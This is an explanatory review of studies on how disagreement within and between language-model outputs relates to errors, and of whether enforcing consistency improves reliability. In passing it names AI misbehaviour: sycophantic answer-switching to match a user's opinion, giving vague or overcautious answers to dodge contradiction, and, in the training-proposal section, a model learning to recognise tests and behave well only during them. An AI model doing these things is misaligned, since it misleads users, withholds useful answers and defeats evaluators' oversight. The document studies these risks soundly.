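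Two answers can agree and both be wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) proves something similar for two models that judge the same claims. Unless we assume something about which claims are true, we can't tell from their verdicts whether the models are both right or have made the same mistake.

### How much error disagreement reveals

Programs are a convenient test case because software can check whether two of them behave alike. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) had 16 models write ten programs for each task, ran the programs on 1,000 generated inputs per task, and estimated how often two programs gave different outputs.

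On 426 basic Python tasks, two programs disagreed 12% of the time, which implies an error rate of at least 6%. The actual error rate was 30%. Checking for any disagreement worked better as a warning, and flagged 69% of the tasks on which a model made mistakes. But when the programs all agreed, their outputs were still wrong 19% of the time. Some of these may not be real mistakes, since a task description can be ambiguous.

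Mistakes are harder to detect from disagreement when a model's answers vary less. Of the basic Python tasks on which GPT-4o made mistakes, disagreement between its answers exposed about 80% at a temperature of 1 and 54% at 0.2.

*Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026) measured the error that inconsistency does not reveal, using small artificial worlds in which the correct probability of an event can be calculated exactly. In one case the correct probability was 69%. A commercial service called Jev gave 84% when asked about the event directly and 97% when asked to choose between two options. These answers were off by 15 and 28 points, an average of about 21. The 13-point gap between them shows only that the average error was at least 6.5 points.

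Across the four systems Chen and Li tested, disagreement revealed between 11% and 52% of the average error. The lowest figure was for Kev, an open-weight model whose two reports differed by only 6 points on average but were off by 29. The highest was for Jev, which was less consistent than Kev but more accurate, with reports that differed by 19 points and were also off by 19.

### Arbitrary and repeated mistakes

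*Semantic entropy*, a well-known way to turn disagreement into a warning, comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. A model answers the same question ten times, and software groups the answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. In the simplest version, if group i contains a share p_i of the answers, the entropy is

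−Σ p_i ln p_i

This is 0 when all ten answers have the same meaning and 0.69 when they split evenly between two meanings.

Researchers often judge such a score by its *AUROC*, the chance that the score rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for a version based only on wording.

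Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model named the correct mutation in some runs and a different one in others. The researchers say the method can't catch a misconception that a model learned in training and repeats every time.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these repeated mistakes, counting a wrong answer as repeated if 15 further samples all had the same meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these mistakes, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on others. The low AUROC nearly follows from the definition, because answers that all mean the same thing have zero entropy, and no correct answer can have lower entropy.

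Among Qwen and Llama models from 2024, larger models made far fewer mistakes that varied between samples, but about as many repeated mistakes, or slightly more. If newer models follow this pattern, disagreement between samples will reveal a shrinking share of their errors.

Different models seldom repeat the same mistake, though. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen repeated one. A second model can therefore expose errors that more samples from the first would not.

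### Direct and stepwise answers

Another way to expose repeated mistakes is to have the same model reach the answer by a different route. Bottman and colleagues' test of operadic consistency does this with three calls to the model. The model answers the whole question without writing out any reasoning, then the first part, then the second part with its answer to the first filled in. A score from 0 to 1 measures how well its answer to the second part matches its answer to the whole question.

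In one case, the question was whom the female star of *Gone with the Wind* married. Answering directly, the model said "Clark Gable", her co-star. Working in steps, it identified Vivien Leigh and then named both of her husbands. The mismatch between the two answers correctly signalled that the direct one was wrong.

The main test ran twelve models, from 4 to 671 billion parameters, on four sets of 403 to 625 two-step questions. Human annotators supplied the steps. For each set, Bottman and colleagues calculated the correlation across the models between how often a model's two answers matched and how often its direct answer was right. They did the same for agreement among ten sampled answers, with and without a chain of thought.

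| Question set | Direct and stepwise answers match | Ten chains of thought agree | Ten direct answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| MuSiQue | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| StrategyQA | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| DROP | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.61 |

The correlations in the first column are high enough to predict a model's accuracy without an answer key for that model. Bottman and colleagues fitted a line to eleven of the models and used it to predict the twelfth model's accuracy to within 3 percentage points on average.

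Logic alone could produce correlations this high, as it could in Chen and colleagues' 2023 tests of compositional consistency. Consider six hypothetical models that are right 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of the time by either route. If success on one route is unrelated to success on the other, and two wrong answers never match, each model's two answers will agree on 9%, 16%, 25%, 36%, 49% and 64% of questions, respectively. The correlation between agreement and accuracy is then 0.99, even though a mismatch gives no special information about how these models combine steps.

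But logic doesn't guarantee a high correlation between inconsistency and error, as the figures of 0.43 and 0.46 show. The correlation is high only if wrong answers rarely match. A model asked the same question ten times may make the same mistake ten times, though this is probably less likely if it reaches the answer in different ways.

The correlation on DROP also depends on the grading. Bottman and colleagues treated "two" and "2" as the same answer, which seems reasonable. Under the benchmark's stricter official rules, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.37. When they had a language model grade the answers instead, the correlations for the four sets ranged from 0.69 to 0.97.

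### Which answers to trust

A correlation across models shows which models are more accurate, but a user wants to know whether a particular answer is right. For about 24,600 pairs of a model and a question, Bottman and colleagues predicted whether the direct answer was right from three measures: the match between the direct and stepwise answers, the agreement among ten chains of thought, and semantic entropy. All three contributed to the prediction. With the other two held fixed, the odds that the direct answer was right were about 3 times as high on DROP, and 9 times as high on MuSiQue, when it fully matched the stepwise answer as when it didn't match at all.

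This analysis pools all twelve models without adjusting for their different overall accuracy, so part of the effect could arise because better models give matching answers more often.

A further test avoids that problem by ranking each model's answers separately. It measured how well a combination of signals, tuned on the other eleven models, ranked the model's right answers above its wrong ones. Adding the direct-stepwise match to agreement among three chains of thought raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.16. For a system that answers only the questions with its highest-ranked answers, it also raised accuracy by about 9 points, averaged over every possible cut-off.

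However, the comparison favours the direct-stepwise match. Bottman and colleagues were predicting whether the direct answer was correct, and their measure includes that answer, while the chains of thought are separate attempts made in a different way. Ten sampled direct answers are a fairer comparison. Used alone, they predicted correctness about as well as the direct-stepwise match on StrategyQA, better on DROP, and worse on HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

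The test on five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2.6, removed this imbalance because all the answers came after a chain of thought. It also needed no human annotators, since another model extracted the steps from each model's own reasoning. Used alone, agreement among three samples was now a better signal than the direct-stepwise match. Adding the match still raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.13 and average accuracy by 2 to 4 points. When the comparison used ten samples instead of three, the gains on StrategyQA and DROP were too small to distinguish from chance.

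The direct-stepwise match therefore seems to provide some information that repeated sampling misses, but less than the first test suggests. The two answers can also differ when the direct one is correct. One question asked what mythology the birthplace of the sculptor Eutychides belongs to, and the model correctly answered "Greek mythology". In steps, it found the city of Sicyon but then replied with the name of a region, because the second step was poorly worded and asked only what Sicyon "is a part of".

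### Agents that take different paths

Disagreement between answers implies an error, but disagreement between paths does not, because an agent can reach the right answer in many ways. Logic alone therefore can't explain any correlation between varied paths and wrong answers. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested for such a correlation using 200 HotpotQA questions. Four models, which could search for a document, read it or give a final answer, each attempted every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs.

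Mehta counted how many different sequences of actions an agent produced in its ten runs on a question. The averages ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Agents were much more accurate on questions where they produced at most two sequences than on those where they produced four or more.

| Model | Accuracy, at most two sequences | Accuracy, four or more | Difference (points) | Difference on easy questions (points) |
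|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 60% | 26 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 53% | 33 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 41% | 45 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 65% | 18 | 11.2 |

Much of the difference comes from how hard the questions are. A hard question can make an agent search repeatedly, which creates more chances for its runs to diverge, and it also makes a wrong answer more likely. Mehta therefore rated each question by how often the four models got it right. The differences are much smaller on the 132 easiest questions, shown in the last column.

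Another analysis controlled for difficulty as a continuous measure and calculated the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy. It was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama, and almost exactly zero for Claude. Mehta suggests that Claude was consistent and correct too often for a relationship to show.

This measure of difficulty could bias the result in either direction. Each model's own successes count towards the difficulty rating, so adjusting for the rating may remove part of a real relationship. But an average over four models can't capture what is hard for a particular model, so some of the effect of difficulty probably remains after the adjustment.

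Agents were sometimes consistently wrong. On the hardest 36 questions, there were 61 cases in which a model produced at most two sequences, and its majority answer was wrong in 52 of them. A high proportion was to be expected, because Mehta defined hard questions as those that the models usually got wrong. About 30% of the 52 were grading errors, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". Across all 200 questions, each model was consistently wrong on 5.5% to 10%. These cases made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's, so checking for inconsistency would miss a larger share of errors in Claude, the more consistent model.

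Comparing final answers across runs helped in deciding when to trust an agent. When Claude, GPT-5 and Llama answered only if three runs gave the same answer, they answered 54% to 62% of questions with 87% to 88% accuracy, compared with their ordinary accuracy of 74% to 82%. The rule barely helped Gemini, whose accuracy rose from 72% to 73%, even though it had the largest difference between steady and varied paths. Gemini may often have reached the same wrong answer by different paths.

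The models' stated confidence predicted wrong answers less well than consistency did. On 100 of the questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.55 for the three models tested, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for consistency.

### Forecasts that cannot all be right

Consistency would be especially useful for judging forecasts, because nobody can check a forecast until the outcome is known. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured inconsistency by how much money a forecaster would lose by betting on its own predictions. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the Democrats win, and 60 cents for the same bet on the Republicans. A trader who sells it both bets collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

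The *arbitrage measure* is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee, in a market whose prices move as people trade. If a forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the measure is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This is zero when p and q add up to 1. For forecasts of 50% and 60%, it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues used as the threshold for a failed check. For two forecasts of 60%, it is 0.04.

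They applied ten such checks to eight models, with and without a chain of thought, and compared the results with the forecasters' Brier scores. Lower scores are better here because, unlike Rabanser and colleagues, they did not subtract them from 1. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions written from news articles |
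|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) within its possible range | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The checks differ partly because some are easy to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the second check perfectly but fails the first, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

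Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply be both more consistent and better at forecasting. For comparison, they correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam, and got 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions. Consistency predicted the Brier scores only slightly better than the exam did, and the group of forecasters was small. Making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate.

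### What prediction shows about cause

In all these studies, the conflicting answers or paths came from separate prompts or runs, so the conflict can't have caused the mistakes. The same was true of Llama's two answers about basketball in AgentCoMa. The conflict must be a symptom of whatever went wrong, or the conflict and the mistakes must share a cause, such as a hard question that makes the model guess.

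The tendency to vary could still cause errors, even if the mismatch between runs does not. For example, an agent that chooses its first search partly at random will sometimes choose a bad one and never recover. Consistent with this, Llama was right 72% of the time on questions where its runs had diverged by the second step, compared with 86% on questions where they diverged later. But the questions where runs diverged early may also have been harder.

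A better test is to change how much an agent varies while keeping the questions the same. Mehta did this on a small scale, with 20 questions and five runs of each. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 reduced the average number of different sequences per question from 3.3 to 2.3 for Llama, from 2.2 to 1.0 for Gemini and from 1.7 to 1.0 for Claude. None of the three became more accurate. In a separate trial, GPT-4o's accuracy rose 9 points at a temperature of 0, so random variation may cause more errors in some models than in others.

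## How could inconsistency cause failures?

A conflict can cause a mistake only when it occurs within a single run, not between separate runs. Suppose a booking agent's instructions include the rule "Tickets are refundable for one day." A customer bought a $300 ticket at 8 p.m. yesterday. At 10 a.m. today she finds a similar flight for $220 and asks the agent to switch her to it if she can get her money back.

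While planning, the agent takes "one day" to mean 24 hours, so it concludes that the old ticket is refundable and buys the new one. When it goes to cancel the old ticket, it takes "one day" to mean until midnight and refuses the refund. The customer now has two tickets and has spent $520.

If the agent had applied either reading throughout, she would have ended up with one ticket. She would have paid $220 under the 24-hour reading and kept her $300 booking under the midnight reading. An agent that stuck to the wrong reading would still make mistakes, such as granting refunds that the company doesn't allow, but it would not sell her a second ticket and then refuse to refund the first.

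The agent could come to act against its plan in several ways, and each has a different remedy.

| Route | What happens in the booking | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible answers | The agent splits the job into separate calls, which assume different readings, and joins the answers in one plan | Answering the related questions together |
| Beliefs that do not guide actions | It still takes "one day" to mean 24 hours, but refuses the refund anyway | Tying the action to the stated reading |
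| No stable state | It never wrote down its reading, so it works out the rule afresh and gets a different result | Writing the reading down |
| Chance departure | An unlikely token sends it to the hotel policy, and it follows the rule there | Steering it back to the usual steps |

### Answers that do not fit together

Splitting a job into separate calls makes conflicts more likely. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models often broke basic rules of probability when they gave their estimates in separate conversations. Stronger models mostly obeyed the rules when they gave all their estimates in one conversation.

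Joining incompatible answers does not always make the result worse, though. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models how likely a patient was to have diabetes (D), first from some measurements (X) and then after revealing the rest (E). They also asked how likely the new measurements would be if the patient did or did not have diabetes. By Bayes' theorem, the answers should satisfy

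P(D | X, E) = P(E | D, X) P(D | X) / [P(E | D, X) P(D | X) + P(E | not D, X) P(not D | X)]

For example, if the first estimate is 30% and the new measurements are twice as likely in someone with diabetes as in someone without it, the final estimate should be about 46%.

The models' final estimates typically differed from the calculated ones by 24 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. For the six models other than GPT-4o, the final estimate predicted the diagnosis less well than the first estimate, so more information made the predictions worse. The calculated estimate did better than the final one for these six models. Combining a model's inconsistent answers therefore worked better than asking for the result directly. The models had to answer with a single character and no reasoning, which may partly explain why their final estimates were so poor.

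A more direct way to test whether inconsistency causes failures is to put a conflicting statement into an agent's reasoning. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* with gpt-oss-20b, which had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. They stopped its reasoning partway, added a sentence asserting that its second-choice move was correct, and made it choose. The model always switched to that move if it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 70%. Even when that probability was at least 95%, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases.

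A conflicting statement within a run can therefore change what an agent does. But the added sentence explicitly named a move, whereas a misread rule would affect the agent's choice less directly. The experiment also doesn't show how often agents write such statements themselves.

### Beliefs that do not guide actions

In these studies, a "belief" is an estimate that researchers get by asking a model or by decoding its internal activity. The researchers don't assume that a model believes things the way a person does.

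Pal and colleagues asked the same seven models for probabilities on 366 questions from a forecasting website. In separate prompts, they had the models bet on the answers at given odds. A model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet on it if the odds imply 45%. Each model bet on the side its own estimate favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet against their own estimates. Every model but one chose the right side when betting on a fair coin, so the task was not too hard.

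However, the betting prompt told the models to form an estimate before betting, and that estimate may have differed from the earlier one. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) sampled several chains of thought about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half the variation in a model's answers came from which chain it had written. A model could therefore act on its belief every time and still appear inconsistent if researchers ask for the belief in one conversation and the action in another.

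Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, avoid this problem by decoding a model's beliefs as it acts. They trained *probes*, simple statistical models that predict a fact from a network's hidden representations, to estimate how an opponent was playing a repeated game. In about 95% of games, the best reply to the probes' estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. This was partly because the models favoured whichever action was labelled "A".

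A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the decoded estimate of the opponent into the prompt, the models' choices changed but their earnings did not reliably rise. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so they may have had trouble working out the best reply even with a good estimate.

Okcu and colleagues measured how reasoning changes the match between belief and action. Their probes estimated the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Multiplying these estimates gave a probability q(s) for each possible state s. From the agent's choices they also inferred a value g(s) for each state. If action a leads from state s to state T(s, a), its expected value is

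V(a) = Σ q(s) g(T(s, a))

The *belief-action gap* is the highest expected value of any action minus the expected value of the action taken. It is zero if the agent takes the action that is best given its decoded belief and inferred values.

Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to act without reasoning to 0.268 after it had reasoned. But the decoded beliefs became less precise, with the share of correct locations falling from 34.8% to 13.1% on states left out of the probes' training. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can bring actions into line with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

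The fall in the gap probably overstates the improvement, because a vaguer belief can shrink the gap by itself. If the agent is equally likely to be somewhere it should go left or somewhere it should go right, both moves have about the same expected value, so neither conflicts with the belief. The researchers also calculated how much the agent would gain from knowing its true state. This gain rose from 0.214 to 0.314, which offsets half of the fall in the gap.

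The inferred values also predict the model's choices poorly. Before the model reasoned, they predicted only 29.2% of its actions in new states, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Three individual failures are easier to interpret. In each, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then moved into the wall.

Stronger models seem to have less of this problem. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's treatment decision reveals anything about a patient's true diagnosis beyond the model's stated probability. It should not if that probability sums up everything the model knows about the patient. The decisions did reveal more, but only a little for the strongest models.

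Smolin and Wilder asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in kidney screening, a hidden-role game and the prediction of social science experiments. For highly capable models, they could infer a single number per case from some of the answers and use it to rank the other answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time. These were single decisions with all the information in the prompt, so an agent on a long task might do worse. In Sobotka and colleagues' games, the gap for GPT-5.4 mini largely closed with two possible actions but reopened with three.

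### Losing track between turns

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can hold on to a choice it hasn't written down. The model had to choose one of ten numbers or objects in secret and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which item it had chosen. GPT-4o's choice changed on 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with objects. It ran at a temperature of zero, so sampling can't explain the changes.

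GPT-4o may never have chosen an item. The text didn't record a choice, so each copy could have picked an item that fitted the answers so far. Luo and colleagues report that models drift in this way unless the chosen item is in the text.

It is less clear whether this drift causes visible mistakes. GPT-4o changed its choice in every game, but the researchers found no contradictions among its answers to the other player. They also trained Qwen2.5-14B on the number game in several ways.

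| Training | Turns on which the choice changed | Games with contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 100% |
| To keep its initial probabilities for the ten numbers | 14% | 100% |
| To give set answers when asked for its choice | 32% | 14% |

The training that most reduced the drift still left contradictions in every game. If the drift were their main cause, reducing it should have reduced them too.

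In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) looked for contradictions within a model's written reasoning. In 84,540 runs, agents could eat one marshmallow at any of 20 steps or wait until the end and receive two. About one run in six ended early. The researchers measured the density of words such as "because", "if" and "but" in the reasoning before each early ending, and checked whether that reasoning contained statements in favour of both waiting and eating.

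Denser explanations contained contradictions more often, but the correlation was only 0.040, so density accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in contradictions. The contradiction rate was 0.43% in the least dense quarter of the explanations and 1.89% in the densest. Part of this small difference may come from how density and contradictions were measured. For example, "Waiting would be better, but I'll eat it now" counts as a contradiction, and its "but" also raises the density score.

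Bogdanov and colleagues reasonably warn against treating elaborate reasoning as a sign of reliability. But their correlation can't show whether contradictions cause failure, because it includes only failed runs.

### Straying from a path that works

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, argues that agents often fail because they stray by chance from a path that works, and calls this a causal mechanism. The evidence comes from Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using tools such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops.

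Lee compares successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, which keeps the model's knowledge, the instructions, the available tools and the difficulty of the task constant. Of 2,286 combinations of model and task, 515 had both successful and failed runs, and 488 of these had enough data for the comparison.

For each task, Lee defines the usual path as the set of tools used in more than half of the successful runs by other families of models. A run's score is the number of tools it shares with this set, divided by the number of tools in either the run or the set. If the usual path has five tools and a run uses four of them plus one other, it scores 4/6, or 0.67. Successful runs scored 0.060 higher than failed ones on average (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077).

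The comparison is good evidence that chance decides some outcomes, since the same model succeeds and fails at the same task. But it does not show that leaving the usual path causes the failures. Lee assumes that the random draws in each run are independent of the run's prospects of success. This assumption would justify concluding that the draws affect the outcome, but not that they do so through the choice of tools. For example, one draw might lead the booking agent to misread the refund rule, and the misreading could then cause both the unusual tool calls and the failure.

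Failure may also cause the departure. An agent that runs into trouble tries other tools, and one that gives up early never reaches the tools that complete the task. The timing fits this explanation. Successful and failed runs differed by 0.012 halfway through, too little to distinguish from zero, by 0.015 three quarters of the way through, and by 0.039 at the end. Most of the difference therefore appeared in the last quarter, when successful runs were completing the task, although Lee interprets the pattern as gradual drift.

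Lee also found that after an unusual tool call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual. Lee takes this to mean that drift reinforces itself. But a detour that needs several calls would produce the same pattern, and the effect was nearly as strong in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7 points).

Lee acknowledges that some unobserved difference between runs could affect both the path and the outcome. To rule this out, Lee proposes copying a run three quarters of the way through, steering one copy back towards the usual tools and letting the other continue.

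Until someone does this, the practical benefit is also uncertain. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs furthest from the usual path would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. The estimate assumes that restarted runs would follow the path as closely as successful runs do, and that this would make them succeed. But runs in the mixed combinations succeeded about 49% of the time overall, so restarting without any guidance might produce roughly half of that gain.

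Most failures on Toolathlon were consistent across runs. The model failed all three runs in 65% of the combinations, and only about 15% of all failed runs came from combinations with mixed results. Chance may matter somewhat more than these figures suggest, because a model will sometimes fail all three runs of a task that it occasionally solves.

### Rival explanations

Inconsistency and failure could also go together because something else causes both. Each explanation makes a prediction that the others do not.

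| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Inconsistency causes failure | Making the steps agree reduces failures, even if each step is right no more often |
| Error causes both | Models contradict themselves only as often as their error rates imply, and not at all where no answer is wrong |
| Difficulty causes both | The link disappears when the tasks are equally hard |
| Training on separate examples causes both | Models with the same knowledge but different training differ in both |

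An experimenter could use the booking agent to test whether inconsistency itself does harm. Suppose the company means 24 hours. The experimenter could write a randomly chosen reading of the rule into the prompt at the planning step and again at the cancellation step. In half of the runs, both steps would get the same reading, and in the other half, the experimenter would randomly choose each step's reading separately. Each step would have the correct reading 50% of the time in both groups, so the groups would differ only in consistency. If the agent always followed the reading it was given, it would succeed in 50% of the runs with matching readings and 25% of the others. A smaller difference would mean that it sometimes detected the conflict and recovered.

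The simplest rival explanation is **error**. If the rule means 24 hours, the agent's mistake was to misread it when cancelling, and the conflict with its plan is only a sign of that mistake. Correcting the misreading would also remove the conflict, with no separate work on consistency. GPT-4.1's score on ConsistencyBench supports this explanation because it was close to what the model's error rate implies, as were the leading models' scores on Kelly and colleagues' families of easy questions. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues likewise warn that when questions have correct answers, a model's ability to solve them can obscure how consistent it is. But error can't explain why the models in Luo and colleagues' game kept changing a secret choice, because no choice was wrong.

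**Difficulty** could make an agent both waver and fail. With a clearer rule, such as "refundable until 24 hours after purchase", the booking agent would probably do neither. This shared cause would explain why the link between varied paths and wrong answers in Mehta's study weakened after an adjustment for difficulty. Lee's comparison holds the task fixed and still finds a small difference between successful and failed runs, which the task's difficulty can't explain. But one run can become harder than another partway through the same task, for example if a search returns a misleading page.

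Pres and colleagues propose **training on separate examples** as the common cause. A model trained this way may learn to interpret the refund rule well enough in each kind of question without learning that the interpretations must match. Some evidence suggests that training can affect consistency. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models the same questions many times, choosing questions for which neither ambiguity nor indifference could excuse a contradiction. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, but models fine-tuned on narrow sets of examples often did. However, the fine-tuning may simply have damaged those models, and the comparison does not control for differences in knowledge between them and the frontier models.

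Consistency can also improve without training that directly rewards it. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested models trained only to predict text and found that larger ones revised their probabilities more coherently, with a correlation of 0.906 between coherence and the logarithm of model size. Coherence also rose with scores on several general benchmarks, so greater overall ability may explain both better consistency and fewer failures.

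## Does making models more consistent make them more reliable?

If contradictions make models fail, removing them should make the models fail less. An experiment that does this is better evidence about cause than a correlation, provided it changes nothing else. This is hard because most ways of making a model more consistent also give it extra computing time, extra training or hints about the right answer, any of which can raise accuracy on its own.

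### The argument for training on consistency

Pres and colleagues give the most general argument for making models more consistent. They blame many failures on scoring each answer separately. For example, a model that flatters its users may give answers that each look reasonable, and the problem shows only when someone compares the answers it gave to users with different opinions. They think curated data and better prompts are unlikely to fix such failures while training ignores how answers relate to one another.

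Their proposal starts with a *consistency function*, φ. Let x₁ and x₂ be two inputs and y₁ and y₂ the model's outputs. R is a relation between the inputs, and S is the relation that should then hold between the outputs:

φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) = 1[R(x₁, x₂) → S(y₁, y₂)] − 1

The bracketed term is 0 if R holds and S does not, and 1 otherwise. So φ is −1 for an inconsistent pair and 0 for any other. One way to train the model is to maximise

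L(θ) + λ E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)]

where θ is the model's parameters, L is an ordinary objective that scores single answers, E is the average over the model's outputs, and λ sets how much consistency counts.

To discourage flattery, R holds when two prompts ask the same thing but reveal different opinions, and S holds when the answers mean the same. For example, x₁ could be the First Lady question and x₂ the same question with "I think it was Eleanor Roosevelt" added. If the model switches from Bess Truman to Eleanor Roosevelt in 30% of runs, the average of φ is −0.3, and the objective would rise by 0.3λ if the model stopped switching. But the rise would be the same whether the model always answered "Eleanor Roosevelt" or always answered "Bess Truman", because only L favours the right name.

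One objection that Pres and colleagues discuss is that the method only moves the difficulty to choosing the relations and checking them. They reply that judging whether two answers agree is easier than writing a correct one. That is plausible, though small models judge agreement imperfectly. When Hu and colleagues had two 4-billion-parameter models judge whether pieces of reasoning supported or contradicted each other, the models agreed with GPT-4.1 in 75% and 85% of cases.

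A model might also learn to avoid contradiction by giving vague or overcautious answers. Pres and colleagues propose preventing this by keeping L in the objective or limiting how far the model can drift from its earlier behavior. They concede that consistency could make a model too rigid for some tasks, and they leave open how serious this problem would be. Strong pressure for consistency could also teach a model a stable picture of itself, which might help it recognise tests and behave well only during them. They respond that a model trained to describe itself accurately should be easier to oversee.

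Pres and colleagues argue for their position but report no experiment that would settle it. *P-Adapters* (2021) tested a similar objective by adding a consistency term to the training of a system built on BERT, an early language model. Answers to reworded prompts became slightly more consistent, but accuracy stayed the same.

### Repairing contradictions at answer time

Contradictions can also be removed without training. The method in *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* checks a model's answers to related questions and repairs any contradictions it finds. On average across 17 models, it raised the share of consistent answer sets by 6.6 percentage points and accuracy on single questions by 2.8 points. GPT-4o's consistency rose most, by 19.7 points.

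The two averages are about what one would expect if both measured the same improvement. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right, its errors are unrelated, and a set of 3.9 questions counts as consistent only if every answer is right. Raising its accuracy to 82.8% would then raise its set score by 6 points, from 42% to 48%. The averages therefore don't show whether the repair corrected some answers by removing contradictions or removed some contradictions by giving the model another chance at hard questions.

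Salla and colleagues separate consistency from accuracy better. Their method turns each answer into a logical statement and passes it to a *solver*, a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true. Suppose a model says that two meetings can overlap and later that the room never exceeds its capacity, when an overlap would exceed it. The solver picks out the conflicting statements, and the model revises one of them. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1:

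| Method | Accuracy on single questions | Consistent sets |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 80% | 56% |
| Chain of thought | 84% | 60% |
| Majority vote of 20 chains | 86% | 63% |
| Solver check | 82% | 88% |
| Solver check and repair | 85% | 94% |

For one model, checking and repair raised the share of consistent sets by 34 percentage points over a plain chain of thought, but raised accuracy by only one point. Accuracy also rose by one point for each of the other four models in this comparison. Majority voting was one point more accurate than repair for all five models, although it left many more contradictions. Most of the contradictions the solver removed were therefore not limiting accuracy.

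Salla and colleagues report that the share of "unknown" answers barely changed under their method. An increase could have raised consistency by itself, because an answer of "unknown" can't contradict anything. The small change is surprising, since the checking step falls back on "unknown" when it finds a conflict.

A set of answers that has been made consistent can still contain mistakes. At 85% accuracy, if each set has about five questions and errors are independent, only 44% of sets would be entirely correct, so about half of all sets would be consistent but contain a mistake. Consistency may still be valuable for its own sake. For example, a timetable with one suboptimal meeting is more useful than one that puts two meetings in the same room at once.

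Making forecasts consistent can guarantee only a small gain in accuracy. The forecaster in the earlier example gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning. If one of them must win, lowering both forecasts to 50% reduces the average squared error from 0.26 to 0.25, whoever wins. In general, if the two forecasts add up to 1 + d, subtracting d/2 from each reduces the average squared error by d²/4, which is only 0.0025 when the forecasts add up to 110%. The forecast for the winner also gets worse, so the gain is guaranteed only for the average of the two. This may partly explain why enforcing consistency did not reliably improve Paleka and colleagues' forecaster.

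### When voting helps

Majority voting targets run-to-run inconsistency. If each of N sampled answers is right with probability p, independently, and N is odd, the chance that more than half are right is

Σ C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N − k), summed over every k greater than N/2

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this approaches 1 as N grows, provided p is above 0.5. If p is below 0.5 and there is only one possible wrong answer, it approaches 0.

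| Chance that one answer is right | 3 votes | 11 votes | 21 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 92% | 97% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 17% |

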